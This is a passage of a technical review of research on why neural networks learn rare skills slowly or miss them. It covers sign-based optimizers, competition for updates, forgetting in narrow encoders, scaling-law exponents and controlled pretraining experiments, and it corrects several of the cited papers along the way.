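*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. It studies a linear regression in which noise in the data dominates the gradients, so the average sign step is proportional to the gradient divided by its noise. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise and doubles the speed, as if N_0 had halved. In language-model pretraining, the paper's formula also tracked the effect of batch size on sign-based optimizers better than the corresponding formula for SGD did.

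However, a single N_0 for all skills doesn't account for differences in noise between features. In that regression, every feature has its own parameter, and weaker features have less noise. A feature's effective learning rate is therefore proportional to the square root of its variance, so a feature with a hundredth of the variance takes ten times as long to learn instead of a hundred times.

In the Resource model, waste also causes only a delay, because every u_i still approaches zero. The model has nothing equivalent to the lasting noise that Kim and colleagues found at a fixed learning rate.

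The way N_0 depends on the learning rate η could explain why people commonly lower η during training. If N_0 = kη² and G is the sum of all p_j u_j, the skills' combined speed is ηG/(G + kη²), which is highest at η = √(G/k). As the network learns, G shrinks and so does the best learning rate. If N_0 grew only in proportion to η, a higher learning rate would never slow learning in these equations. Liu and colleagues conclude that N_0 probably grows faster than linearly in large language models, since lowering the learning rate helps them. This is weak evidence because lowering the learning rate could help for other reasons. Liu and colleagues mention one, which is that real training moves in finite steps.

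### How long each skill takes

The equations have a simple solution. Dividing the equation for skill i by p_i u_i leaves a right-hand side that is the same for every skill, so (ln u_i)/p_i must also be the same for every skill at any moment. Calling this common value ln C gives

u_i = C^(p_i)

where C falls from 1 toward 0. In other words, u_i^(1/p_i) is equal for all skills throughout training, which Liu and colleagues call a conserved quantity. Raising each skill's u_i to the power 1/p_i should therefore place all the learning curves on top of one another. In the Geometry model it approximately did, except for very rare skills, where the large exponent magnifies small errors.

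SGD on orthogonal skills follows the same relation, with C = e^(−2ηt), where η is now the ordinary learning rate. Competition for updates therefore changes how long a network takes to get from one combination of skill levels to the next, but not which combinations it passes through. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the rare skill is at 40% when the common one reaches 99%, both in the Resource model and under SGD.

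To find that time, substitute u_i = C^(p_i) into the equation for any skill:

dC/dt = −ηC / (Σ_j p_j C^(p_j) + N_0)

Integrating from C = 1 gives

ηt = Σ_j (1 − C^(p_j)) + N_0 ln(1/C)

The first term is the sum of all skill levels, so it cannot exceed the number of skills. The second is the wasted time. For skill i to reach 99%, C^(p_i) must fall to 0.01, which makes the second term 4.6N_0/p_i, so the wasted time grows as 1/p_i.

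With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 again and N_0 = 0, the rare skill is at 40% when the common one reaches 99%, so ηt = 0.99 + 0.40 = 1.39. When the rare skill reaches 99%, the common one is almost complete, and ηt = 1.00 + 0.99 = 1.99. The rare skill takes 1.4 times as long as the common one, compared with nine times as long under SGD. The table shows how waste restores the ninefold gap.

| N_0 | ηt when the common skill reaches 99% | ηt when the rare skill reaches 99% | Ratio |
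|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.99 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.44 | 2.45 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 6.60 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6.51 | 48.0 | 7.4 |

### One skill at a time

The *Domino model* is the limit of the Resource model with no waste and very unequal frequencies, p_1 ≫ p_2 ≫ p_3 ≫ .... At the start, p_1 u_1 makes up nearly the whole denominator, so du_1/dt = −η and every other skill stays constant. The first skill improves linearly and is fully learned after time 1/η. Its gradient then vanishes, the second skill gets all the updates, and the process repeats.

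Learning n skills takes a time of n/η, however rare the last one is. With power-law frequencies and α above 1, the loss left after the n most common skills is proportional to n^(−(α−1)), as in the quantization model. Since the number of steps S is proportional to n, the loss falls as S^(−(α−1)), which gives

α_S = α − 1

Under the quantization model's assumption that the time to learn skill n grows as n^α, the exponent is (α − 1)/α instead. (Liu and colleagues swap the labels of these two exponents in one passage, but their derivations give them as stated here.) For α = 1.5, doubling the training time lowers the loss by 29%, compared with 21% in the quantization model.

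A power law does not satisfy the assumption behind this derivation, since neighboring skills far down the list have nearly equal frequencies. But the Resource model gives the same exponent without a strict sequence. For an endless power-law list of skills, the learning-time formula becomes

ηt ≈ K × ln(1/C)^(1/α) + N_0 ln(1/C)

with a constant K, and the loss falls as ln(1/C)^(−(α−1)/α). While the first term dominates, ln(1/C) grows as t^α, and the loss falls as t^(−(α−1)). Once the second term dominates, ln(1/C) grows only in proportion to t, and the exponent drops to (α − 1)/α. Any fixed N_0 above zero therefore leads back to the quantization model's exponent in the end. With α = 1.5 and N_0 = 0.01, the two terms are equal when the network finishes roughly the 3,800th skill.

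The Domino model also predicts that α_N and α_S are equal, because both are α − 1. The replicated Chinchilla fit is closer to this prediction than to the quantization model's, but the original Chinchilla constants are not. Like the quantization model, the Domino model gives an exponent of zero at α = 1. Liu and colleagues do not claim that it fully describes language models.

### Sparse parity with different Adam settings

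To test the exponents in trained networks, Liu and colleagues repeated the original multitask sparse parity experiments with different values of Adam's β_1 and β_2. They set both to 0, which gives SignGD, and also combined β_1 = 0.9 with β_2 = 0.9, 0.999 and 0.9999.

For the settings that gave the lowest loss, both the size exponent and the step exponent tended to fall between (α − 1)/α and α − 1. The Resource model would produce a step exponent in this range with a moderate amount of waste. This is an easy test to pass, because at α = 2 the two predictions are 0.5 and 1, and a wide range of results would lie between them. The researchers also measured the slope over only a tenfold range of training, from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, in a network with 300 hidden neurons. In the original experiments by Michaud and colleagues, the step exponent at α = 1.4 was 0.45, above even the Domino model's prediction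 of 0.40.

The measured size exponent was consistently lower with β_2 = 0.9 than with the usual 0.999. This is a problem for both models, since each predicts an exponent of α − 1 and neither derivation gives the optimizer any effect on how many skills a network can hold.

Unfinished training might explain this. Every network trained for 100,000 steps, and if the larger ones had not yet learned all the skills they had room for, a slower optimizer would make extra size look less useful. Unfinished training might also explain the results in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026), which measured the size exponent in regression on random features. The exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for a rough equivalent of Adam and 0.31 for a method that solves the regression directly. The first two methods stopped after 2,000 steps, while the direct solution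 needs no steps. Plain sign descent gave 0.08 ± 0.19, which is too uncertain to rank.

### Prerequisite skills

A skill can also start late because it builds on others. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50 hidden neurons on strings of 32 bits. It had to produce three answers for every string:

- the parity of bits 1 and 2
- the parity of bits 3 and 4
- the parity of bits 1 to 4

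The third task is the hardest to learn from scratch, because learning a parity becomes exponentially harder as the number of relevant bits grows. But its answer is also the parity of the answers to the first two tasks. The three tasks appeared equally often, and the network began to improve at the third right after it reached perfect accuracy on the first two.

Competition for updates could explain this order too, because a four-bit parity has a weak gradient at the start. As a control, the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the other two. The network took much longer to learn this task, so it must have reused something from the first two tasks when it learned the original third one. It may have combined the two earlier answers, or it may just have benefited from having already learned that bits 1 to 4 matter. The control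 does not distinguish between these explanations.

To model the dependence, Liu and colleagues multiply the third skill's rate of learning by

B = (s_1 s_2)^γ

The factor B is meant to stay small until both prerequisites are nearly complete. The paper gives γ = 0.01, but B is then already 0.91 when both prerequisites are 1% complete, so the third skill would start almost at once. An exponent well above 1 gives the intended delay. With γ = 10, for example, B is about one millionth when both prerequisites are at 50%, and 0.82 when they are at 99%.

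The control was harder to fit. With a constant frequency of 0.0045 for the unrelated parity, the equations matched only the first 2,000 steps, so the researchers raised the frequency in the equations to 0.08 from that point on, although the task's real frequency never changed. They argue that the gradient for a parity grows once the network gets close to a solution. That is plausible, and the product of two parameters in the equations of Nam and colleagues has such an effect, but in the Resource model the researchers added it by hand.

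The same method can describe larger networks of prerequisites. If either of two skills is enough to start a third, B becomes the larger of s_1^γ and s_2^γ. In one simulation of a three-skill chain, the order of learning followed the chain even though the first skill was the rarest and the last the most common. In another simulation, learning of one skill sped up and slowed down several times as other skills started or finished. Liu and colleagues eventually want to solve the reverse problem of inferring frequencies and prerequisites from real learning curves, but have not yet done so. The shape of one curve is unlikely to be enough, since a prerequisite and a competing skill can both delay a rare skill.

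### Separate parameters for separate skills

Skills compete for updates only if they use the same parameters. Liu and colleagues call a network *modular* if each skill has its own group of parameters. They estimate that learning n very unequal skills takes time proportional to √n in a modular network, compared with n in a non-modular one.

Each SignGD step moves the parameters the same total distance, so a shorter path takes fewer steps. If n orthogonal skills each require a movement of length 1, learning them one after another takes a path of length n, while learning them all at once takes the diagonal, which has length √n. For two skills, the first path is two sides of a square and the second is its diagonal. For 100 skills, the lengths are 100 and 10. A modular network follows the diagonal because each skill, however rare, determines the signs of its own parameters' updates.

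The saving therefore depends on unequal frequencies. Equally common skills that share all their parameters already move along the diagonal under SignGD, so separating them would save nothing. The Resource model cannot show any of this, because without waste its skill levels always add up to ηt.

Liu and colleagues simulated the Geometry model with 1,000 skills, comparing random directions with a modular version that ties each skill to a single parameter. The modular version had higher loss early in training, because it used as many updates on rare skills as on common ones, but lower loss later. Its later advantage disappeared when the model had nearly enough dimensions for every skill. The early disadvantage agrees with Kunstner and Bach's finding that, in a model where each pair of tokens has its own weight, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent for α above 1. Learning everything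 at the same pace is inefficient when a few common tokens account for most of the loss.

The researchers then trained actual networks to square two numbers, x and y. The value of x was always random between −1 and 1, while y was zero 99% of the time. They used Adam on 1,000 examples and counted a task as learned when its mean squared error fell below 0.001. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, learning y² took at least twice as long as learning x² for almost all of 100 random starting points. When they split the network into separate halves, one for each number, the tasks took about equally long in most runs.

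The threshold makes the comparison uneven. If the error is an average over all examples, a network that always answers zero for y² has an error of 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002. In that case, the rare task counted as learned once its error had halved, while the error on x² had to fall by about 99%. The split network may therefore have learned y² less well than the equal times suggest. Even halving the error on y² took twice as long in the shared network, which strengthens the evidence for competition.

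Dividing a network this way requires knowing the skills in advance, and nobody has a list of the skills involved in language. Liu and colleagues mention that mixture-of-experts models already use a form of modularity, sending each token through only some of their subnetworks. But what each subnetwork does is learned during training, so the parameters may not end up divided by skill.

### Giving more weight to hard tokens

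If rare skills fall behind because their gradients are weak, giving their examples more weight should help. The frequencies of skills in text are unknown, so Liu and colleagues used the loss as a substitute, since a rare skill should have a higher loss than a common one at any point in training. They multiplied each token's loss by the loss itself, which gives a token the model predicts with 1% probability 6.6 times the weight of one it predicts with 50% probability. Focal loss, an established method for unbalanced classes, similarly reduces the weight of easy examples.

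They trained GPT-2 Small on web text for 10,000 steps, using the weighted loss for the first part of each run and the ordinary loss for the rest. Weighting the first 2,000 steps lowered the validation loss fastest. Longer periods helped less, and some made training slower than with no weighting. Those 2,000 steps were also the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its maximum, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the weights from that of the learning-rate schedule.

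The researchers attribute the fact that weighting stopped helping to noisy tokens. Some tokens, such as the digits of a random serial number, are unpredictable however long the model trains. Early in training, the model can still learn to predict most high-loss tokens. Later, after it has learned many of them, unpredictable tokens make up a growing share of the high-loss tokens that remain, so weighting by loss mostly amplifies noise.

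The Resource model suggests a more direct way to estimate frequency. With a squared loss, the loss on skill i is u_i² = C^(2p_i), so the ratio of two skills' frequencies equals the ratio of the logarithms of their losses. If two skills both start with a loss of 1, and one falls to 0.5 while the other falls to 0.9, the first should be about 6.6 times as common. The estimate assumes that skills are independent and that their losses can reach zero. An unpredictable token, whose loss never falls, would look like an extremely rare skill and get a very large weight.

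Other weighting methods have the same problem. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) warns that methods based on the model's uncertainty can favor tokens that are ambiguous or hard to learn. One alternative is to score tokens with a reference model and train only on the useful ones, but this requires training the reference model too. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) avoids this extra training by using fixed word statistics from the training text. These statistics describe how distinctive a word is, but predicting a common word can still require a rare skill.

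A more promising signal is whether the model is about to learn something. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and recorded when the loss on each of a billion sampled tokens dropped. They then ranked text samples by the share of tokens in each sample that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000 on, they showed the model more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

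In a second experiment, they predicted how much further each sample's loss would fall and used those predictions to adjust the mixture throughout a run of 5 billion tokens. The speedup settled at about 12%, so with this signal the benefit lasted beyond the early steps. Neither scheme gives extra weight to unpredictable tokens, because their loss does not drop. A rare skill gets extra weight only once the model is close to learning it, so these results do not show that extra weight would help with a skill the model has barely begun to learn.

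## Why a narrow network forgets rare tasks

In the Resource model, a network can learn a rare skill late, but it never loses what it has learned. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which a narrow network learns a little about a rare task, forgets it before the next example arrives, and never masters the task however long it trains. They wanted to explain why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss, and later tested their explanation on language models.

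### Many tasks, one encoder

In their *regression-mixture model*, each input x is a list of random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance one. Task k has frequency p_k and its own set of features, which are directions b_k1, b_k2, … in the space of inputs. For each feature, the network has to output the number

√λ_kj × (b_kj · x)

which has variance λ_kj. All the feature directions are at right angles to one another, both within a task and between tasks. If a task's variances fall slowly with j, the network needs many features to do it well, so the researchers call that task more complex.

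The network is linear. A shared encoder of width m compresses the input to m numbers, and a separate decoder for each task turns these numbers into the answer. A label on each example selects the decoder. Since no two tasks share a decoder, they compete only for the encoder's m dimensions.

### Ranking features by utility

The encoder passes on the part of the input that lies in an m-dimensional subspace. Let c_kj be the share of feature b_kj, measured by squared length, that lies in this subspace. It is 1 if the encoder captures the feature completely and 0 if it misses it. The rest of the input is statistically independent of what the encoder passes on, so no decoder can recover it. With the best possible decoders, the loss is therefore

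L = Σ_k p_k Σ_j λ_kj (1 − c_kj)

The shares c_kj add up to at most m, because the subspace has m dimensions and the features are orthogonal. Raising one share from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by p_k λ_kj, the feature's *utility*. The loss is therefore lowest when the m features with the largest utilities have a share of 1 and the others have a share of 0. The remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of the features left out. Huang and colleagues prove this with a standard theorem about eigenvalues.

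Suppose three tasks have frequencies of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and the jth feature of each task has variance j^(−2), giving 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The table ranks the features of all three tasks by utility. In the last column, the rare task's frequency is raised to 0.1 and the other two are scaled down in proportion.

| Rank | Rare task at 0.05 | Rare task at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 (0.700) | Common task, feature 1 (0.663) |
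| 2 | Middle task, feature 1 (0.250) | Middle task, feature 1 (0.237) |
| 3 | Common task, feature 2 (0.175) | Common task, feature 2 (0.166) |
| 4 | Common task, feature 3 (0.078) | **Rare task, feature 1 (0.100)** |
| 5 | Middle task, feature 2 (0.063) | Common task, feature 3 (0.074) |
| 6 | **Rare task, feature 1 (0.050)** | Middle task, feature 2 (0.059) |
| 7 | Common task, feature 4 (0.044) | Common task, feature 4 (0.041) |

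At a frequency of 0.05, the rare task's first feature ranks sixth, so a network of width 5 learns nothing about the task. The same network trained on the rare task alone would learn its first five features and explain 89% of its variance, so only competition from the other tasks prevents the network from learning it. Raising the frequency to about 0.062 would be enough for the width-5 network to learn the first feature. At 0.1, that feature ranks fourth, so a network of width 4 can learn it. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

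In the quantization model, a network learns each skill completely before starting on a rarer one. Here the features of different tasks are interleaved, so the third feature of a common task can come before the first feature of a rare one. The rare task gets its second feature only at width 13, after the common task has seven and the middle task has four.

A task with no features in the encoder does no worse than it did before training, because its decoder can output zero. In the Geometry model, which has no separate decoders, the rare skill in the triangle did worse after training than before.

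### Experiments with 32 tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the ranking with 32 tasks and inputs of 1,024 numbers. Every task had the same variances, j^(−2), and the task frequencies followed a power law with α between 0.5 and 2. They trained each network for 100,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and drew new examples at every step. The total loss and the losses on individual tasks closely followed the predictions.

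The next table applies the ranking to the rarest of the 32 tasks. It gives the width at which the encoder should have room for that task's first feature, even if all features with the same utility rank ahead of it.

| Data exponent α | Frequency of the rarest task | Predicted width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 34 |
| 1 | 0.77% | 46 |
| 1.5 | 0.24% | 70 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 119 |

When variances are equal, frequency alone determines which task gets its first feature next. To separate utility from frequency, the researchers also made the rarer tasks more complex. In the more extreme version, tasks needed between 2 and 12 features to cover 90% of their variance. The order of learning then no longer followed frequency, and the network learned the third feature of the most complex task before some later features of more common tasks, as expected from the features' utilities.

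The simplest version gives each task a single feature, so a network of width m should learn exactly the m most common tasks. In experiments with 17 widths from 1 to 64, networks first learned each task at the predicted width or at the next width tested.

They also trained six networks, with widths from 8 to 256, for a million steps. The tasks with enough utility were close to zero loss by 100,000 steps and stayed there, while the others did not improve over the next 900,000. This supports the claim that more data cannot make up for a narrow encoder, at least in the regression-mixture model. The theory predicts the same, because the ranking describes the lowest loss on unlimited examples.

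### When a rare feature survives

The ranking describes the end of training, but a narrow network does see rare examples along the way, and each one pulls the encoder toward the rare task. Suppose the encoder already holds the m most useful features of the common tasks, and let μ be the utility of the weakest of them. If a rare example tilts that encoder direction by an angle θ toward a rare feature with utility u, the encoder gains a share sin²θ of the rare feature and loses the same share of the common one. The loss changes by

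(μ − u) sin²θ

If u is greater than μ, the tilt lowers the loss, and training increases the tilt until the rare feature has replaced the common one. If u is smaller, training reverses the tilt. The *critical width* for the rare feature is therefore the smallest width at which μ is no greater than u.

In the three-task example, the two more common tasks' features can be ranked together by utility. The fifth has a utility of 0.063 and the sixth has 0.044. The rare feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks sixth overall and its critical width is 6. At width 5, it would have to replace the middle task's second feature. That would lower the loss on each rare example by 1 and raise the loss on each middle example by only 0.25, but middle examples are five times as common, so the overall loss would rise.

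At width 5, a network that ignores the rare task has the lowest possible loss, so a better optimizer would only reach that solution sooner.

### The limit on common-task gradients

Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of width mainly through a bound on the gradient from the common tasks. If u_1 is the largest utility among these tasks, the size of their combined gradient on the encoder is at most

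2 √(u_1 × δ)

where δ is the *residual*, the part of the common tasks' loss that the encoder has not yet removed. The common tasks can move the encoder only through what it does not yet explain, so their gradient must be weak once the residual is small. If the encoder is as good as possible for the two more common tasks in the example, the residual is 0.30 at width 5 and 0.035 at width 50. The bound falls from 0.91 to 0.31.

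This guarantees weak gradients in a wide network, but not strong ones in a narrow network. The common tasks' gradient is exactly zero at every width when the encoder holds the best features for those tasks, even if the residual is large. The more important difference between wide and narrow networks is how strongly the common tasks pull the encoder back after a rare example has tilted it, which depends on μ.

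The experiments show a close link between the residual and rare-task learning. Huang and colleagues measured how much of a task's variance lay in the encoder's subspace, then subtracted the share that a random encoder would capture. For all four values of α, this measure stayed near zero for the rarest task while the residual was above a threshold calculated from the theory, and rose steeply below that threshold. However, width changes the residual and the critical width together, so the experiment cannot show which one matters.

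The paper is also inconsistent about which tasks are common. It defines them as the smallest group that makes up at least 80% of the examples, and counts three at α = 1. But with 32 tasks, the three most common make up only 45% of the examples, and reaching 80% would take 14.

### Updating and forgetting

The smallest case of forgetting has one neuron and two tasks, each with one feature of variance 1. The neuron points at an angle θ from the common task's feature and 90° − θ from the rare task's. With learning rate η, a gradient step on the common task decreases θ by η sin 2θ, and a step on the rare task increases it by the same amount. For small angles, sin 2θ is about 2θ, so a step on the common task multiplies θ by 1 − 2η and a step on the rare task multiplies it by 1 + 2η.

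With η = 0.01 and one rare step for every nine common ones, the angle shrinks by a factor of 0.98⁹ × 1.02, or 0.85, every ten steps. The neuron keeps turning toward the rare task and back again, by less each time. During a gap of G common steps, the angle shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2ηG), so only 14% of it remains after 100 common steps.

Huang and colleagues simulated a similar case with a rare task that made up 10% of the examples. A single neuron specialized in the common task. With two neurons, each specialized in a different task, so the network kept the rare one.

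By the same reasoning, wider networks forget more slowly when tasks have many features. Over a gap of G steps of training on only common tasks, a small tilt toward a rare feature is multiplied by about e^(−2ημG), where μ is again the utility of the weakest common feature in the encoder. In the three-task example, μ is 0.063 at width 5 and 0.0007 at width 50. With η = 0.01 and a gap of 1,280 steps, the narrow network keeps about 20% of the tilt and the wide one about 98%. These figures assume plain gradient descent, and AdamW would change them.

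Researchers in continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, have long studied this problem as *catastrophic interference*. Huang and colleagues cite Ramasesh and colleagues, who also found less forgetting in larger models when studying image recognition.

### Varying only the gap

To test whether forgetting between examples matters, Huang and colleagues changed the timing of the rare examples but kept their overall frequency constant. They withheld the rare task for G steps, then put enough rare examples into one batch to restore the task's usual share of the data. G ranged from 64 to 1,280. At a frequency of about 0.06% and a batch size of 512, that batch contained roughly 20 rare examples when G was 64 and 390 when G was 1,280.

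In narrow networks, the encoder learned some of the rare task after each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks retained more and added to it with each injection. By the end of training, longer gaps between injections had reduced the rare-task signal at every width, but much more steeply in narrow networks. The common tasks were largely unaffected.

The researchers think of what a wide network retains as a partial memory of the batch. They argue that such memories can help a network find a general solution by letting it combine evidence from examples that arrive far apart.

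The utility ranking explains part of this result. A frequency of 0.06% corresponds to α = 2, which gives a predicted width of 119. The networks with widths of 32 and 96 were too narrow to hold the rare task at the lowest loss, while those with widths of 128, 192 and 256 had room for it. But the ranking depends only on overall frequency, so it doesn't explain why the gap would matter.

In the one-neuron example, the order of common and rare steps does not affect the final angle, as long as the angle stays small. Each step multiplies the angle by a fixed factor, and the product is the same in any order. Taking 90 common steps and then ten rare ones therefore gives the same final angle as taking one rare step after every nine common ones.

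The gap may matter because a single batch can change the network only by a limited amount. Huang and colleagues capped the size of each gradient, and AdamW also limits how much an unusually large gradient changes the network. A batch with 390 rare examples may therefore teach the network less than 20 separate batches with about 20 rare examples each. The decay between injections is direct evidence of forgetting, but some of the difference at the end of training could come from weaker learning at each injection.

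### The argument from infinite data

Huang and colleagues begin their paper with a more general argument, based on the scaling law

L = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

They compare training on infinite data with *compute-optimal* training, which chooses the number of parameters N and training tokens D to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. They state that the loss above L0 falls as N^(−0.46) with infinite data and as N^(−0.34) with compute-optimal training. They conclude that a large enough model trained on finite data learns something that a small model would miss even with infinite data.

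They quote Chinchilla exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data, but the scaling law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. In that paper, 0.46 and 0.51 describe how fast the best model size and the best amount of data grow with computing power, and they come from two different estimation methods. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and warns that the literature contains both kinds.

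The following correction is not in the paper by Huang and colleagues. Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget, raising N by 1% means lowering D by about 1%. At the best combination, this exchange leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The data term is then a/b times the parameter term, and the loss above L0 is

- (1 + a/b) × A/N^a with compute-optimal training
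- A/N^a with infinite data

Both curves have the same exponent, a, and differ only by a constant factor. The published exponents for compute agree with this. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* gives an exponent of 0.154 for the fall in Chinchilla's loss above L0 as compute grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best model size grows as compute to the power b/(a + b), or 0.45. Dividing 0.154 by 0.45 gives 0.34 for a.

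The conclusion survives, but it depends on the ratio of the two model sizes. A compute-optimal model has a lower loss than a smaller one with infinite data only if it is larger by a factor of more than

(1 + a/b)^(1/a)

| Source of the exponents | a | b | Required size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 10.1 |
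| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.348 | 0.366 | 6.8 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which sets a and b equal | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 |

Under the replicated fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a model of about 10 billion parameters would need infinite data to match a compute-optimal model of 70 billion, and a smaller model could never match it. With a single exponent, the required ratio is the same at every scale, but it would have grown with model size if the exponents had been 0.34 and 0.46.

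No experiment has tested the formula at infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on at most about 500 billion tokens to fit it, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found that its forecasts get worse over much shorter extrapolations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold with infinite data.

The formula also assumes part of the conclusion, because its term A/N^a does not depend on D, so every model size has some loss that more data cannot remove. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret this term as the shortfall of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters. Even if they are right, the shortfall could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from missing rare tasks. The regression-mixture model shows how a network could miss whole tasks, but the scaling law alone does not establish that language models do.

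### Why rare features cannot share dimensions

The regression-mixture model excludes rare features completely once the encoder is full. The ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues can instead keep rare features in superposition, because they are seldom active at the same time as the features they overlap with. In the regression-mixture model, each example belongs to only one task, but its input has a random value along every feature direction, including those of the other tasks, so the features are all active at once.

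Nonlinear decoders would not help, because for normally distributed inputs and a linear encoder, the best estimate of any feature is already a linear function of the encoder's output. Overlapping directions would therefore always cause interference, and a ReLU could not remove it because the features would never be inactive.

Most features of language are absent from most passages, so a language model could probably keep a rare feature at a width where the regression-mixture model would drop it. Guo and colleagues estimated that a width of a few hundred could be enough for 10,000 sparse features. The widths predicted by the utility ranking are therefore unlikely to apply to language models. The order might apply better, since in Guo and colleagues' experiments, networks that were short of space also dropped the rarest features first.

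Assuming that tasks have separate features also makes rare tasks harder to learn. If several tasks use the same feature, its utility is the sum of its utilities for those tasks. Suppose we replaced the rare task in the example with two tasks that each have a frequency of 0.05 and share the same first feature. That feature would have a utility of 0.1 and rank fourth, so a network of width 5 would learn it. A rare task that uses only features of common tasks would need no extra width, because the encoder would already have every feature its decoder needs.

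## Rare skills in controlled language-model pretraining

The regression-mixture model's predictions are hard to test on language models because the same skill appears in too many wordings for anyone to count how often ordinary text requires it. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing two tasks that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain and adding them to pretraining data at frequencies they chose.

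### Two invented tasks

The researchers picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and assigned each a number from 0 to 99. Each example consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, two other tokens stand for true and false, and the answer is the "true" token if the first number is smaller than the second and the "false" token otherwise. In the modular-addition task, the answer is the token for the sum of the two numbers, modulo 100. Guessing gives the right answer about half the time in the first task and 1% of the time in the second.

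Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. To do well on the test pairs, a model has to work out the hidden order or the addition rule from the training pairs.

Huang and colleagues inserted these examples into the Dolma text collection and trained open language models from the OLMo family in five sizes, labeled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B. The labels are approximate, and the 4M model has 7.0 million parameters. Width ranges from 64 to 4,096, and all but the smallest model have 16 layers. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens in about 50,000 steps.

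In the comparison runs, each batch held about 4.2 million tokens. The table gives the resulting frequencies and the average number of times each training pair appears in 50,000 steps.

| Examples per batch | Frequency per token | Appearances of each training pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| One every ten batches | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |

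The paper gives 7.8 × 10⁻³ as the highest frequency, which does not match its description of about 1,000 examples per batch. That figure would be right if every 512-token sequence contained a four-token insertion, so the two ends of the range were probably counted differently.

### What each size learned

The larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones. In the paper's heat maps, almost all the successful runs were larger models at higher frequencies, according to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*. In modular addition, only the larger models showed *grokking*, and only when the task was common enough. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

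The clearest comparison is between models with equal loss on ordinary text. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, the task loss fell along roughly the same curve for every model size. With one example per batch, the smaller models left this curve one after another, and their task losses leveled off at different values. A large model reaches a given loss on ordinary text in fewer steps, and so after training on fewer task examples. More training on the task therefore cannot explain its lower task loss.

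The larger models also had a lower task loss for the same computation when there was one example per batch. This supports the regression-mixture model's prediction that small networks miss rare tasks. However, the quantization model also predicts this without any forgetting, so these results cannot show why the small models failed.

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted N examples every N batches, with N equal to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, which changed the gap between examples but kept their overall frequency constant. The loss was almost the same for small gaps and higher for large ones. The quantization model does not explain this difference, but forgetting between examples would. The limit on how much one batch can change the network could also contribute, as in the synthetic version of the experiment.

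### Task features in the activations

Huang and colleagues then looked for the features a model needs for each task. For the comparison task, the feature is a single direction along which the 100 tokens lie in their hidden order. They found such a direction in the first layer of a model that had learned the task. When they replaced the activation along it with the value from another example, the model's answer changed as expected in 96% of cases, which shows that the model uses this direction to answer.

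For modular addition, the features are waves of different frequencies across the numbers from 0 to 99. Earlier researchers had found such waves in small networks trained on the same task. Huang and colleagues counted a wave if it explained at least twice its equal share of the variance in a layer, then summed the counts over all layers.

Both kinds of feature appeared earlier in larger models and at higher task frequencies, and models that had them usually did well on the test pairs. These results are consistent with the regression-mixture model's prediction that a wider encoder captures more of a rare task's features. They are weaker evidence about the cause, since any model that solves the tasks this way must represent these features. The wave counts are also biased against the smallest model, because it has half as many layers to count.

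### Do the gradients interfere?

The most direct test of interference compared gradients in the first layer's most affected neurons. The researchers calculated the gradient of the comparison loss over all 10,000 pairs and called its direction the task direction. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the gradient from the rest of the batch, which was ordinary text. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model. They concluded that ordinary text interferes with the task in the small model but hardly at all in the large one.

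Part of this difference would appear even if the gradients were random. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. The models' widths, 192 and 2,048, give 0.07 and 0.02, close to the measured spreads of 0.09 and 0.02. The gradients have more entries than the width because they cover several neurons. But if they cover the same number of neurons in both models, random directions would still make the spread in the 20M model about 3.3 times as large as in the wider model.

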